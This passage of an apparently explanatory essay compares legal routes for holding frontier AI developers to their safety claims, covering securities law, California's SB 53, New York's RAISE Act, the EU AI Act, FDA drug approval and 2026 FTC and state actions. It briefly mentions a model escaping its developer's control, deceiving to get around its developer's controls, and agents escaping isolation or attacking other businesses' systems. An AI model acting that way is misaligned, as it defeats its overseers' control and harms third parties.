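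By contrast, a serious falsehood in the prospectus could be very expensive. Hindustan Times put the sale at 980 million shares for $83 each. If the truth came out and the price fell to $53, buyers could claim up to $30 a share, or about $29 billion. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that something else caused part of the fall. But the law protects investors' money, so a person who is harmed by a model and owns no shares can't use it.

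Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, and not the public, can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

### State laws on frontier models

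California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

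The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and that involves one of a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their plans. Both bans exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

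This exception makes SB 53 very different from the laws on advertising and share sales:

| | The claim was false, but the developer had good evidence | The claim was true, but the developer had no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FTC rules on advertising | Can be a violation | Is a violation if the claim was objective and mattered to customers |
| Section 11 on share offerings | The company can be liable | The company is generally not liable |
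| SB 53 on catastrophic risk | No violation if the statement was reasonable and in good faith | Probably no violation, unless the statement misled people in some other way |

A good argument for the exception is that developers can't measure catastrophic risk precisely and would publish as little as possible if they faced a fine for every honest mistake. But a careless developer may also believe its own claims, so the exception works well only if courts take the word "reasonable" seriously and ask what tests the developer ran.

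The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody dies or is injured. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have a break-in that injured nobody and reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report it.

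Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the law. Anthropic had endorsed the bill and wrote that the requirements would formalise practices it already followed. If so, the law required little new work from Anthropic and put more pressure on rivals that had done less. But a company that already follows its plan takes on a new risk, because the state can now fine it for stopping.

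In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by the way it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's safety plan required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the plan's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and it did not think this model could. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

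The dispute reveals a weakness in the Act. The company writes the plan it has to follow, so unclear wording gives it a defence. OpenAI's reading may be what its staff intended, but people relying on the published plan could not have known that. Regulators could reduce the problem by interpreting ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies. Only California's attorney general can bring a case under these provisions, so The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI under them.

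The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Zvi reports revenue of $16.8 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone would not deter a developer of that size, though the publicity might.

New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

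Illinois' SB 315 adds audits to this approach, so auditors can check whether a developer keeps its published promises. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given a developer a defence against some injury lawsuits if a licensed private body had certified its model. An injured person could then have lost even if the certificate was a mistake. California's AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would make it easier to discover a lenient auditor's record.

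### The EU's power to look inside

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power to check developers' claims. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A developer can try to rebut this presumption, but it has to supply the arguments and evidence. If these are inconclusive, the developer must meet the Act's stricter duties for models with systemic risk.

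Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. They can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties in several steps:

1. It can demand documents and information. The demand must state its purpose and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
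2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can be fined for refusing access or giving misleading information, as well as for breaking the main duties. Zvi puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.1 billion, which would raise the maximum in 2027 to at least $990 million.

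Outsiders can't see a developer's evidence, but the Commission can ask for the records without first proving that a model is dangerous. However, developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so an unsafe model may already be in use while officials wait for answers.

The EU requires a check before sale for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. The company usually performs the check itself. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for systems like these to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

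| Law | What the company has to show | To whom | When | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | A reasonable basis for objective advertising claims | The FTC | The evidence must exist before the claim, but the FTC usually asks later | Usually an order; fines for breaking it |
| Securities Act | An accurate account of material facts and risks | Investors and the SEC | Before selling shares, whether or not it has released a model | Compensation for investors' losses |
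| California SB 53 | A safety plan, compliance with it and summaries of risk assessments | The public and the state | By release, with continuing duties | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety plan and prompt incident reports | The public and a state office | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Tests and measures that reduce the risk | The European Commission | Before and after release, without prior approval | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible withdrawal |
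| US drug law | Safety and effectiveness for a stated use | The Food and Drug Administration | Before sale | The company can't sell the drug |

### What drug makers have to prove first

Only the rule in the last row of the table keeps a product off the market when the evidence is inconclusive. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress imposed this requirement after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1962, it also required drug makers to show that the drug works, with evidence from well-controlled studies.

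Drug companies must supply evidence long before they can sell a drug. A company normally has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results before testing a new drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company then usually tests the drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and finally hundreds or thousands. It submits the results to support particular uses and doses, and the FDA must refuse approval if there is too little information to tell whether the drug is safe.

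On the burden of proof, US law treats a powerful AI model more like a dietary supplement than a drug. A company can generally sell a supplement, unlike a drug, without proving it safe. If the FDA wants to remove a supplement as unsafe, the government has to prove that it is. The agency received reports of heart attacks and strokes among users of the weight-loss ingredient ephedra in the 1990s but did not ban it until 2004.

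There are good reasons not to copy drug approval exactly. A drug has a stated use and patients whose health doctors can measure, whereas customers use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes. Drug trials and model tests both miss rare harms. The FDA therefore monitors drugs after approval, which works when early cases of harm are few and treatable, but not when the first could be a catastrophe.

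Two features of drug regulation would transfer well to AI. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use after weighing its benefits against its risks, and an AI regulator could likewise approve a model for customer service but not for running a power station. The FDA also reviews a drug before the first human trial. A similar review before a developer gives a new model internet access could prevent harm during testing.

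Patients have died waiting for good drugs, and people could also die because of delays to useful AI models. That is a reason to require approval only for the few models that might cause mass casualties.

### Enforcement in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It sets no fine for a company that ignores it, and nobody can use it to stop a release.

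The next day the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI developers, CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The FTC had begun the inquiry in the summer, so the Accord had not prompted it. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, points out how close together the Accord and the FTC's confirmation came.

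In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirms that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Under30CEO's *FTC Investigation Targets OpenAI and Anthropic*, citing Axios, adds that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC had not filed a case.

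If a developer advertised that it tests its agents in secure isolation, the FTC could use the developer's incident records and marketing materials to check whether the company already knew of escapes when the advertisement ran. An outsider could not check this, because only the company knows when it learned of each incident.

The FTC would find it harder to act on an incident that did not contradict any of the developer's claims. It can also ban unfair practices, but it must show that the injury was substantial, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. The harm to a business whose systems were attacked by another company's agents might meet the first two conditions. The developer would probably argue that the model's wider benefits outweighed the harm, and the FTC would have to prove otherwise.

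Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in mid-October, according to Engadget. Under30CEO reports that they accuse the company of misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. The lawsuit could make evidence public, because each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other. Like the FTC's demands, though, it isn't evidence that the accusation is true.

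The Accord could still matter in court if companies use it in their advertising. The FTC has long treated a broken public promise as a possible deception, even when the company had no legal duty to make it. A developer that tells customers an outside auditor has approved its safety controls under the Accord must have that approval. A developer that signed the Accord but never mentions it to customers would run much less risk.
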